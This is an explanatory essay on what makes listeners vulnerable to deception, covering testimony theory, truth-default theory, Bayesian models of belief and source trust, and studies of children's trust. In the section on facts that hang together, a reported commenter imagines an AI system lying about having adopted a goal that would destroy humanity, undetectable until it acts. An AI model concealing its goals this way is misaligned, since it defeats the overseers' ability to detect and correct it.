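# Vulnerability to deception and the role of independent information

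## What makes a listener vulnerable to deception?

To deceive someone is to deliberately cause them to believe something false. Whether an attempt works depends on the speaker, but also on what the listener already believes, whom else they can ask, and how much time they have to check. Philosophers study these factors in the theory of testimony, where "testimony" means anything one person tells another, and psychologists study them in research on lie detection. The same questions arise for a population that relies on a few newspapers, agencies or AI systems. At that scale, they concern epistemic security, which is a society's ability to keep forming accurate beliefs despite error, manipulation and failure of its sources.

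Suppose Ruth, a mechanic, and Colin, who knows little about engines, look at the same used car on a cold morning. When the seller starts it, bluish smoke comes out of the exhaust. He tells them it is condensation and will clear once the engine warms up, although his garage has told him that the engine burns oil. Colin has seen exhausts steam in winter, so the explanation fits what he believes about cars. But it conflicts with Ruth's belief that condensation comes out white and that a blue tint points to oil in the cylinders. Beliefs like these, which a listener already holds about a subject and can compare with a new claim, are called background beliefs.

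The seller has told a lie, which is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. This is roughly the traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), though some philosophers also count statements that nobody is meant to believe, such as a guilty witness's denial in the face of overwhelming evidence. Deceiving someone requires actually getting them to believe something false, so if Ruth disbelieves the seller, he has lied to her without deceiving her. If he had heard the condensation story from the previous owner and believed it, he would have misinformed both buyers without lying to either.

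The seller also says that the engine had a complete overhaul last year, but it only had an oil change and new spark plugs. This is an exaggeration, which overstates the size, certainty or importance of something partly true. It is harder to catch than a pure invention, because a buyer who rings the garage and asks whether it worked on the engine will hear "yes". To expose the exaggeration, the buyer would need to know how much work an overhaul involves. The garage has to take the engine apart, and its invoice will list that work.

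Finally, the seller truthfully mentions that the car passed its safety inspection last month, but he says nothing about the oil. This is selective truth, which misleads with true statements by leaving out others that matter. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression, and distinguishes it from the lie of omission, in which the deceiver passively fails to share something relevant. The seller is doing both. Ruth has no belief that contradicts his statement, because the statement is true. To become suspicious, she would have to know that such an inspection covers brakes, lights and tyres but reveals little about wear inside the engine.

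### Vulnerability, gullibility and the opposite error

A listener's vulnerability to deception is the chance that they end up with a false belief because someone wanted them to. It depends on how likely someone is to try to deceive them and how likely the attempt is to work, and both vary with the subject and the speaker. Ruth is hard to fool about exhaust smoke, but she may be as easy a target as Colin when she buys a pension. The definition covers existing beliefs as well as new ones because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a deceiver can succeed by maintaining a false belief that the listener would otherwise have dropped. If Colin had already decided that the smoke was steam, the seller's remark could still deceive him by stopping him from asking anyone.

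Gullibility is a character trait, a readiness to believe people whatever the subject. Research gives little support for explaining Colin's mistake this way. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews work on whether trusting people are worse at telling lies from truths. A large replication found no relationship between general trust and accuracy. Trusting people judged more statements to be honest, whether the statements were true or false, and a meta-analysis found that people differ very little in how accurately they detect lies. These results are evidence against a general talent for spotting liars, but they don't show how much it helps to know the particular subject, which is the difference between Ruth and Colin.

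A car buyer who believes nothing that sellers say will seldom fall for a lie, but he will also walk away from every good car whose owner describes it honestly. He can still be deceived by a double bluff, in which the speaker tells a distrustful listener the truth to make him believe the opposite. Measures that make listeners less likely to believe lies tend to make them more likely to reject the truth, and vice versa. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2021) reports that suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

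For this reason it helps to have a measure that counts both errors. Discernment is the difference between how much a person believes true claims and how much they believe false ones. Take a listener who believes 90 of every 100 true claims and 60 of every 100 false ones, a discernment of 30 points. A warning about dishonest sellers brings the figures down to 70 and 40. The listener is now less vulnerable, since fewer lies succeed, but discernment is still 30 points, and the listener has paid for the protection in true beliefs. (The numbers are invented; the pattern is the one Levine describes.)

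### Why nobody can check everything

Colin could try to verify everything the seller says about the mileage, service history, ownership papers and smoke, but each check would rely on further testimony from the garage, the registry or a repair manual. Ruth relies on testimony too, since she probably learned what blue smoke means from a teacher or a book. Some trust has to come before the checking is complete, and philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what entitles a listener to it.

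David Hume argued in 1748 that trust in testimony needs evidence. Our confidence in what people tell us, he wrote, rests on "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lays out the inference: this person is telling me something; this person, or people like him, have generally been reliable about such things; so he is probably reliable now, and what he says is probably true. On this view, Colin should believe the seller only as far as the past record of such sellers supports. But hardly anyone has checked enough testimony to have such a record, and few philosophers today defend Hume's position in full.

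In 1764, Thomas Reid treated trust as the proper starting point. If we learned to believe others by reasoning from experience, he argued, belief would be weakest in childhood and grow with experience. But children believe readily, and experience teaches them restraint. Reid concluded that nature gives us a disposition to believe what we hear, matched by a disposition to speak the truth. Critics reply that this view permits gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines an extraterrestrial who drops what looks like a diary in English. In her view, a reader would be irresponsible to believe it without any reason to think that it really is in English or that its author was not being ironic. Defenders of Reid answer that needless scepticism is also a vice.

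### Vigilance and the truth default

Hume and Reid were arguing mainly about what listeners are entitled to believe. Psychology studies what listeners actually do, and Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that trust and checking go together. They use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental checks by which people judge what they are told and who tells them. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each of them is watching, mostly without noticing it, for the occasional person who is careless or aggressive. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but a vigilant listener may still believe nearly everything.

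One kind of check is on the speaker. A reliable informant must be competent enough to have genuine information and benevolent enough to share it. Source reliability is the probability that a speaker is both informed and honest on the matter, and it varies with the topic and the occasion. The seller surely knows his car and might be a trustworthy guide to anybody else's, but he has a motive to mislead a buyer about his own. Judging reliability case by case takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely on quick general impressions instead. In one experiment they describe, participants judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs shown for a tenth of a second, and those judgments correlated at 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit. This shows that such impressions form quickly, but not that they are accurate.

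The other kind of check, a plausibility check, compares the content of a claim with the listener's background beliefs before the listener accepts it. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, so Sperber and colleagues suggest that listeners use only the few beliefs that come to mind as they interpret the sentence. To make sense of "it's condensation", a listener has to think of exhausts, cold air and steam, and will notice if one of those thoughts clashes with the claim. A clash does not by itself show who is wrong. A listener who has little regard for the speaker rejects the claim, while one who holds the conflicting belief weakly and sees the speaker as an authority gives up the belief. A listener who is confident in both the speaker and the belief has to become less confident in one of them, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought.

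How plausible a statement seems therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, gives the example of a journal article in his field reporting that people distinguished lies from truths with 36% accuracy. Any reader can see that 36% is poor, but only someone who knows the literature can see that it is hard to believe. It is three standard deviations below the average of earlier studies, and few known mechanisms would push people below chance.

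Levine's own theory gives checking a smaller role. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, introduced the truth default, the tendency to take statements as honest unless something triggers suspicion. According to his later summary, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the possibility of a lie does not even come to listeners' minds. He considers this sensible because communication could not work without it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to the occasional liar. His favourite example is of laboratory studies in which a researcher's assistant poses as a fellow participant. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so they almost never detect the lie.

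Sperber and colleagues had already raised a difficulty for any theory of default trust. If people examine a claim only when circumstances call for it, how do they recognise those circumstances without already being vigilant? They also questioned some of the evidence. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they later tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had accepted every sentence at first and the distraction had kept them from correcting the false ones. But readers can infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When another team used sentences that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic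 acceptance disappeared. Colin knows nothing about the subject, like Gilbert's participants, but unlike them he has money at stake, so neither experiment settles how he would respond.

The theories predict much the same outcome for the two buyers. Colin accepts the seller's explanation, either because nothing triggers suspicion or because his check finds no conflict. Ruth doubts it, and on Levine's account the blue tint would have to be her trigger. How people discover lies outside the laboratory is a separate matter, and often involves evidence that turns up later.

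### Prior, likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the truth default with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account. On this account, listeners weigh the information they have by how diagnostic they think it is, much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Whether or not people reason this way, Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a report should change their beliefs.

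The prior is the probability a listener gives a claim before hearing anyone assert it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write C for the claim and R for the report. The probability of C given R is P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R), and the probability that C is false given R has the same form with "not C" in place of C. Dividing one by the other removes P(R) and leaves the rule in odds form:

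odds of C after the report = odds of C before the report × likelihood ratio

Both buyers think there is an even chance that the seller is reliable. A reliable seller will call the smoke harmless exactly when it is, while an unreliable one will call it harmless half the time, whatever the truth. The probability of hearing "harmless" is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 if the smoke is harmless and 0.25 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Colin knows nothing about smoke and starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, so hearing "harmless" moves him to 3 to 1, or 75%. Ruth has seen the blue tint and starts at 5%, or 1 to 19, so she moves to 3 to 19, or about 14%.

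They heard the same words and trusted the speaker equally, so only Ruth's prior protects her. It protects her only as far as it is accurate. If this were the one case in twenty where the smoke is harmless, she would be rejecting a true statement. The likelihood ratio matters too. If a seller would say "harmless" whatever the cause of the smoke, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's belief. A listener in the truth default skips this calculation and accepts the report as true.

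Colin cannot change his prior by looking at the exhaust, but he can ask someone else. A second report multiplies the odds again by its own likelihood ratio, but the full ratio applies only if the source is independent, meaning that its errors do not share a cause with those of the speaker being checked. A mechanic whom Colin picks and pays would normally qualify, but a friend of the seller who repeats what the seller told him would not.

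## Why is a listener who knows little easier to mislead?

The calculation for the two buyers covered only their beliefs about the smoke. But the seller's claim that the smoke is harmless is also evidence about whether to trust him. Ruth thinks the claim is almost certainly false, so she has a reason to trust him less, while Colin has none. A falsehood therefore does more harm to a listener with few background beliefs than the calculation suggests. Such a listener believes it more readily and, because he doesn't lose trust in the speaker, will believe the next one just as readily.

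### Belief and trust after a claim

In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model of how a listener's belief in a claim and trust in the speaker change together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes its two assumptions. A reliable speaker always asserts a true claim and denies a false one. An unreliable speaker asserts the claim with a fixed probability a, whether or not it is true. The listener does not know whether the speaker is reliable.

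Write h for the listener's prior and r for source reliability. The listener can come to hear the claim in three ways:

- The claim is true and the speaker is reliable. This has probability hr.
- The claim is true and an unreliable speaker happens to assert it. This has probability h(1 − r)a.
- The claim is false and an unreliable speaker asserts it. This has probability (1 − h)(1 − r)a.

These add up to hr + a(1 − r). The listener's new belief is the share of this total in which the claim is true, and his new trust is the share in which the speaker is reliable:

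belief after the claim = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

trust after the claim = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

The earlier figures for the two buyers came from this model, with r and a both at 0.5. Now suppose a friend has recommended the seller, so both buyers are initially 80% sure that he is reliable. An unreliable seller would still call the smoke harmless half the time, so a(1 − r) is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Colin's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.5, or 90%, and Ruth's rises from 0.05 to 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%. Both have multiplied their odds by the same likelihood ratio of 9, but only Colin now believes the claim, which is false.

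Colin's trust in the seller is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, the same as before. Ruth's has dropped to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 29%. The seller then tells them that the car has never been in an accident. Neither buyer has any idea whether this is true, so both start at 50%. Colin again ends up 90% sure, while Ruth gets only to 64%. She knows no more than he does about the car's past, but she is protected because she has already heard the seller say something implausible about a subject she does know.

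This protection depends on Ruth using her knowledge when she hears the claim. Madhyastha (2026) models listeners under mental strain in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, a work in progress. These listeners blend their own prior with a 50-50 one, and the most limited listener gives their own prior a weight of only one sixth. If Ruth were that distracted, her prior would rise from 5% to 42.5%, and after hearing the seller's claim she would be 87% sure that the smoke was harmless. The one-sixth weight is an assumption, because Madhyastha tested the model by classifying claims from fact-checking datasets and did not measure how tired readers weigh their priors.

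Real liars do not choose what to say by tossing a coin, but Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption that they do as the least a listener can suppose about a speaker whose methods and motives he doesn't know. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a similar model from axioms about rational choice. In that model, a listener who only partly trusts a signal behaves as if it were a mixture of the signal as described and something else, weighted by his degree of trust.

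### When trust changes

A reliable seller calls the smoke harmless exactly when it is, so the listener expects him to make that claim with probability h. An unreliable seller makes it with probability a. Hearing the claim multiplies the odds that the seller is reliable by h/a, so trust falls when h is below a and rises when h is above a. For Ruth, h/a is 0.1, and a second claim she finds equally implausible would cut her trust from 29% to about 4%.

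Colin's trust stayed at 80% because his initial belief and *a* were both 0.5. His belief started at 0.5 because he knew nothing about smoke, and *a* was 0.5 because Bovens and Hartmann use that value when they have no reason to choose another. But a dishonest seller wants to sell the car, so he is unlikely to call the smoke a fault, and *a* should be close to 1. At *a* = 1, Colin's belief rises only to 83% and his trust falls to 67%. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain can make up for a little of what the listener doesn't know about the subject.

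If Colin instead thinks a swindler would be unlikely to invent this particular story, and sets a at 0.2, the same false claim leaves him 95% sure it is true and raises his trust to 91%. A liar can therefore do well with an unusual and specific story, as long as the listener knows too little to find it implausible.

### Do people revise their trust?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people treat a claim as evidence about the person who makes it. In one online experiment, 131 participants rated the reliability of speakers such as "a clinical nurse specialist" or "a drug addict" from 0 to 10, then read a claim by the speaker and rated the speaker again. Some read expected claims, such as that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink. Others read unexpected ones, such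 as that one of the best remedies is valium. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points after expected claims and fell by 1.12 after unexpected ones, even though nobody had told the participants that the unexpected claims were false.

Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and did not clearly find the fall in trust after unexpected claims. Expected claims again raised trust, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by an estimated 0.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. The unexpected claims may have surprised this group less. A similar group of workers, before hearing who had made these claims, rated them 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness, compared with 2.96 among the mostly Swedish university volunteers in the first round. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, claims closer to the middle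 of the scale should change trust less.

A further experiment, with 416 participants, did not mention reliability. Participants read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim, and that the same speaker later made a neutral one, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the second claim. Those who had first read an unexpected claim rated it 0.64 points lower than those who had first read an expected one. This is the same carry-over that left Ruth at 64% about the accident. A third group, which read only the second claim, rated it 0.56 points higher than the "unexpected" group and 0.09 points lower than the "expected" group. This suggests that an implausible claim lowers trust in a speaker more than a plausible one raises it, but neither of the third group's differences met the researchers' standard for a clear result.

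These experiments varied how expected a claim was, not how much the listener knew. They support the mechanism that protects Ruth, but they did not test whether people like Colin are deceived more often.

Collins and colleagues also found that participants treated an unreliable speaker's claim as evidence for the opposite, which the Bovens and Hartmann model cannot produce. Participants rated a claim before and after learning who had made it. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by about 2 points, while unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in another. In the model, even a completely unreliable speaker's claim should leave belief unchanged, because it carries no information.

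The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for this. The listener considers every possible value of x, the probability that the speaker reports correctly, from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 0 (always wrong, or "anti-reliable"). Trust is the average of these values, weighted by how probable the listener thinks each one is. Write m for this average:

belief after the claim = mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

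After hearing the claim, the listener multiplies the weight on each x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If h is 0.5, every weight is halved and rescaling restores it, so Colin still learns nothing about the speaker. But suppose Ruth starts with weights proportional to x, which gives an average trust of 67%. A claim to which she gives a prior of 5% lowers her trust to 52%, and a second such claim lowers it to 42%. Because her trust is now below 50%, she will treat whatever the seller says as evidence for the opposite.

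### Exaggeration

Both models treat a claim as simply true or false. Exaggeration, however, involves a quantity, and a listener who knows little is at a disadvantage in judging it even if his best guess is right.

Suppose that a fund manager tells two acquaintances that his fund gained 30% last year, when it really gained 10%. Both would have guessed 10%. One follows such funds closely, and her uncertainty about the figure has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The other has only a vague idea, with a standard deviation of 50. Both allow for error in what the manager says, with a standard deviation of 10. If all these uncertainties follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average:

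new estimate = prior mean + w × (claim − prior mean)

w = (prior standard deviation)² / ((prior standard deviation)² + (error standard deviation)²)

For the informed listener, w is 25 / 125, or 0.2, and her estimate rises from 10% to 14%. For the uninformed listener, w is 2500 / 2600, or 0.96, and his estimate rises to 29%. The manager would have to claim a gain of about 106% to raise the informed listener's estimate to 29%.

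The informed listener also finds the claim more surprising. Given the uncertainty in her prior and the error in the report, she would expect the manager's figure to fall within about 11 points of 10%, so 30% is 1.8 standard deviations away. The uninformed listener would expect it to fall within about 51 points, so for him 30% is only 0.4 standard deviations away. If something has to trigger suspicion, this exaggeration might make her suspicious but is unlikely to have that effect on him.

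The calculation leaves out the fact that exaggerating can make a speaker less believable. Because w does not depend on the size of the claim, a manager who claimed a gain of 130% would raise the informed listener's estimate to 34%, which is absurd. A real listener would conclude at some point that he was lying and stop adjusting the estimate. Someone who doesn't know what such funds usually earn would reach that point only at a much larger claim.

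### Facts that hang together

Ruth's prior of 5% sums up many separate things that she knows about engines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI safety, describes in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* how such knowledge can expose a liar. Facts have causes and effects, so a false statement about one of them will conflict with others, and the liar may have to lie about those as well. In his example, somebody falsely claims to have been on a business trip. When a friend asks what it was about, the liar says that the negotiations are confidential. The friend is delighted that the firm trusts the liar with such things and wants to ring the boss to say thank you, so the liar has to claim that the boss is out of the office.

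A liar who doesn't know a subject can't tell which lies about it are safe, because a statement that looks arbitrary to him may contradict many things an expert knows. Yudkowsky imagines picking up a pebble from a driveway and telling a geologist that it came from a beach. He supposed the geologist would notice, but in *Dark Side Epistemology* he reports that a geologist corrected him. Most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so that lie would have worked, whereas a claim that the pebble came from a mountain would have looked wrong. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) turns the same idea into a formal model, in which the audience's knowledge limits the lies open to a speaker.

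A small difference in what listeners know can make a large difference in how easily they are misled. Suppose that the seller's claim of an engine overhaul has 20 consequences that a buyer could check, such as a bill for new piston rings or a week without the car. If a buyer has a 2% chance of knowing the truth about each one, the chance of knowing at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If the chance for each is 20%, the chance of knowing at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. The better-informed buyer would therefore almost always catch the lie, even though she knows only four of the 20 facts on average.

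The 99% figure assumes that knowing one fact makes a buyer no more likely to know another, which is rarely true. At the extreme, one buyer in five knows all 20 facts and the others know none. A buyer still has a 20% chance of knowing any given fact, but the lie fails only 20% of the time. The calculation also assumes that buyers make every comparison they can, whereas Sperber and colleagues think that only a few beliefs come to mind. If the better-informed buyer thinks of only one in ten of the relevant facts she knows, her chance of using any given fact falls from 20% to 2%, and her chance of catching the lie falls back to 33%.

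Readers of the essay objected that people mostly don't check for lies. One commenter wrote that he could not fool God but could get what he wanted by telling blatant lies to human beings, who rarely try to sort out the lies and aren't very good at it. Yudkowsky answered that people underrate the benefits of honesty because those benefits involve risks that nobody can foresee. He had already conceded in the essay that many lies go undiscovered, but his claim that liars underestimate the danger could be true even if most of them get away with it.

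Other commenters pointed out that some lies have few consequences that a listener can check. People can lie about their own motives, especially if the motives were vague and the lie sounds more plausible than the truth. One commenter imagined an AI system that falsely denied having adopted a goal that would destroy humanity, and saw no way to catch the lie until the system acted on the goal. An expert on exhaust smoke has no advantage over Colin when the seller explains why he is selling the car. Even Colin's friends, who know him well, could only compare the seller's account with what he does afterwards.

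A liar who meets a contradiction can also attack the fact that contradicts him. Yudkowsky's example in the second essay is creationism. Defending it against a biologist would mean lying about almost every part of an organism, so most creationists, he argues, instead misdescribe the theory of evolution, and then what scientists mean by "theory". A lie about particular facts thus leads to lies about general laws and the rules of reasoning, and someone who accepts the false rules will no longer see the contradictions.

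A listener can reach the same position even if nobody lies about the rules. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues that beliefs can survive contrary evidence even when people reason rationally, because an observation contradicts a belief only in combination with auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect the two. People can therefore attribute some of the contradiction to those assumptions instead of the belief. If Colin's neighbour tells him that an overhaul would have left a bill for parts, Colin can suppose that the garage lost it. He doesn't know how often garages lose bills, so he has no grounds for rejecting that explanation.

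### Why true statements get through

A true statement that leaves out important facts passes a plausibility check, and in the Bovens and Hartmann model it can even increase the listener's trust in the speaker. Suppose Ruth has noticed an inspection certificate on the dashboard and is 95% sure the car passed. When the seller says it passed, her trust in him rises from 80% to 88%. She is now more likely to believe what he says next, although he has told her nothing about the oil.

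*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models listeners who can resist true but misleading statements by asking why the speaker chose them over the other true statements available. In one example, an investigator paid by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of statement matters. Ten patients took a drug, and a listener thinks it equally likely that eight improved or that only three did. The investigator has time to describe three patients, and all three improved. With a random pick, the probability of this is 47% if eight improved and 0.8% if three did, a likelihood ratio of 56. A credulous listener, who assumes the investigator wants to inform, goes from 50% to 98% sure that eight improved. But an investigator who wanted to promote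 the drug would have described three improved patients either way. For a listener who is certain of this motive, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should stay at 50%.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) describe the general method in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. The listener judges how likely a statement would be in each possible state of the world by imagining what the speaker would choose to say, given their goal. This can make a weak argument backfire. If the investigator had unlimited time and still described only three improved patients, a listener who knew he wanted to promote the drug would suspect there were no others.

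This kind of vigilance can make a listener discount good evidence. In the example, a listener who considers the two motives equally likely ends up only 59% sure, even if the investigator was in fact picking patients at random. Fang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their model. Credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners need more statements, but they infer the truth more accurately, even from a speaker who only wants to persuade.

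People do take a speaker's motives into account. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) reports two experiments, with 626 and 555 participants in the United States, who read about financial, property and medical decisions. Participants discounted advice from selfish speakers who stood to gain by manipulating them. When the speaker would share in the listener's gains, an incentive made participants trust the advice more.

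Colin can discount what the seller says in the same way, since everybody knows what sellers want. But working out what a seller has left out takes knowledge of the subject. Ruth knows that the seller could have shown them a recent compression test, which measures how well the cylinders hold pressure, and she can ask why he mentioned only the safety inspection. Colin doesn't know that such a test exists, so he draws no conclusion from its absence.

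### Listeners with false beliefs

Ruth has done well so far because her beliefs about engines are true. The formulas for belief and trust depend on the listener's prior but not on whether the claim is true. If the smoke were harmless and Ruth's teacher had taught her otherwise, she would treat an honest seller who said it was harmless the same way she treated the liar. She would be 32% sure of a true claim, and her trust in him would fall from 80% to 29%. Colin, who knows nothing, would be 90% sure of the claim and would rightly go on trusting the seller.

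A dishonest speaker can take advantage of this by telling such listeners what they already believe. Even a listener who follows Bayes' rule can come to trust the wrong person this way. If a listener is 95% sure of something false, hearing a speaker repeat it raises the listener's trust in that speaker from 80% to 88%. The speaker's next claim, on a subject the listener knows nothing about, will then leave the listener 94% sure it is true. The same claim from an honest speaker who had contradicted the false belief would leave the listener only 64% sure.

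Merdes and colleagues find this especially troubling in Olsson's model, where a listener's prior can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. A listener with false beliefs who hears two truths that seem implausible may conclude that the speaker habitually lies, and so believe the opposite of a third truth. They add that if a listener updates after each report, instead of reconsidering all the reports together, the final beliefs depend on the order of the reports. Real listeners can hardly avoid updating one report at a time, since they don't know what they will hear next.

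Merdes and colleagues also ran simulations to see how well such listeners learn. Each simulated listener heard ten reports on one claim from one source and revised belief and trust after every report. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of settings. Listeners who started with an even prior and a trust of two thirds ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of a listener who never revised trust. A source that consistently lied misled all of them, because they began with mild trust and took its consistency as a sign of reliability.

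Correct background knowledge did not always help the simulated listeners. Those that followed Olsson's model judged the source's reliability better when their prior matched the claim's true base rate, especially if the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false. But their beliefs improved only in some conditions. When the source was highly reliable and the base rate was extreme, they did worse than listeners without that knowledge, because they relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports. The simulations did not include listeners with false priors, so the case against false priors rests on the equations.

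Mistaken distrust can also become permanent when listeners talk to one another. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated networks of 50 listeners who received evidence about a true claim and passed on their opinions. Listeners who revised their trust usually approached the truth faster at first than those who didn't. In some runs, however, the network split into groups with opposite beliefs, and the split lasted because each group had come to treat the other's statements as evidence for its own view. This happened even though none of the listeners had a motive to prefer either answer. Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, similarly conclude that a learner who follows Bayes' rule can become unable to learn if background beliefs shape how the learner interprets testimony and the testimony in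 turn shapes those beliefs.

All these listeners judge speakers by what they already believe. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with judging speakers by outcomes, as when researchers compare pregnancy test results with who turns out to be pregnant. A buyer who could find out how this seller's last ten cars had run could estimate how far to trust him without knowing anything about exhaust smoke.

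## Are people who know less deceived more often?

The models predict that Colin is easier to fool than Ruth. Studies of real people support a narrower claim than "ignorance makes people easy to deceive". Knowing little about a subject seems to matter most when a claim doesn't conflict with anything the listener believes and nothing else has made them suspicious. Outside those conditions, other things can matter more. Many three-year-olds will follow a speaker who has already misled them seven times in a row, and some adults send large sums to a stranger whose story they seriously doubt.

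### Three-year-olds who keep believing

Young children know less than adults, so they should be the easiest people to deceive. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (*Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, 2010) tested how long three-year-olds would go on believing an adult who was always wrong. The adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups, and the child could search one cup. Before the child chose, the adult either said the sticker was under the empty cup or silently put an arrow on that cup. Each child played eight times.

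All the children searched the wrong cup at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to choose the other cup and found the sticker about five times out of eight, according to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*. Those who heard the adult speak found it 1.4 times on average. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told* reports that nine of the 16 children in this group never found it. Reminding them that the adult had been tricky did not help.

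Before the first game, a child knows as little about where the sticker is as Colin does about what the smoke means. But after each search, the child can work out that the adult's statement was false. In Olsson's model, a listener who starts with the same 67% trust as Ruth would drop to 50% after discovering one false statement and 40% after two, and would search the other cup from the third game on. The children had enough evidence to stop trusting the adult, so not knowing where the sticker was can't explain why so many of them kept believing.

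The arrow group did better with the same feedback, but perhaps not because they distrusted the adult. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals* re-examines two studies for this reason, including *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*. A child misled by an arrow might still trust the person who placed it and decide that the arrow means "not here". It is harder for the child to decide that "it's under the yellow cup" means the opposite.

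Some young children also believe a speaker over what they have seen themselves. In Ma and Ganea's *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Most three-year-olds looked where the adult said it was, while four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen it hidden. Jaswal's *Believing What You're Told* (2010) found that 30-month-olds repeatedly trusted claims that conflicted with an event they had just seen. The children who believed the adult already had the knowledge they needed to reject the false claim.

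However, what children say or do may not show what they believe. *The Quest for Truth* describes children who had tested a surprising claim and so knew it was false. Even so, 43% or 29% of them still endorsed it, depending on which kind of experimenter they had met. They may have agreed with an adult out of politeness. Politeness is less likely to explain the results of the sticker game, where following the adult seemed to mean losing a sticker, although the researchers gave the children all the stickers at the end.

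### What changes around the age of four

Four-year-olds know more about the world than three-year-olds, but they also have more self-control and more experience of other people. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that different parts of vigilance appear at different ages. Three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. Children did not understand until age four that what a known liar told them was false. They also began to recognise lies from somebody described as wanting to deceive them at around four, and kept improving at this until about age six.

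*Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) considers three explanations for this change. The first is that three-year-olds realise a speaker may be misleading them but lack the self-control to act on it. But five studies by Gail Heyman and colleagues found no robust correlation between self-control and resistance to deception. Three-year-olds can also reject a confident adult's statement when it contradicts what they see or remember, though in Ma and Ganea's task they first had to see that the adult was unreliable.

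Another explanation is that young children can't yet grasp that a statement or belief might be false. Mascaro and Morin doubt this too. Children of about two joke by calling things by the wrong names, and they use "no" to contradict people. Even at 18 months, infants expect a true statement to correct someone's false belief.

Mascaro and Morin prefer the explanation that young children have the necessary abilities but expect people to be honest. *Epistemology for Beginners* calls this the "Optimist Epistemologist Hypothesis". Three-year-olds playing hide-and-seek will announce where they are going to hide, and they rarely take an obvious chance to mislead an opponent. They can easily point at an empty box when asked, but pointing at it to fool somebody does not seem to occur to them. After researchers in one experiment taught them to mislead an opponent with an arrow, they could also do it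 by pointing, so they probably had not thought of it before.

If this is right, three-year-olds lack a belief about people, and learning more about cups and stickers wouldn't help them. Colin has that belief, since he knows sellers sometimes lie, but he lacks Ruth's beliefs about engines. The two kinds of ignorance need different remedies, and comparing a three-year-old with a five-year-old doesn't separate them.

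Older children come closer to Colin's position. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) had children aged four to nine search for rewards using testimony that was sometimes wrong. In their first experiment, with 102 children, and in a later one, they found that children remained biased towards testimony beyond preschool age, particularly when the testimony was uncertain. Children who are old enough to know that people can mislead them may still trust what they are told when they have little other information.

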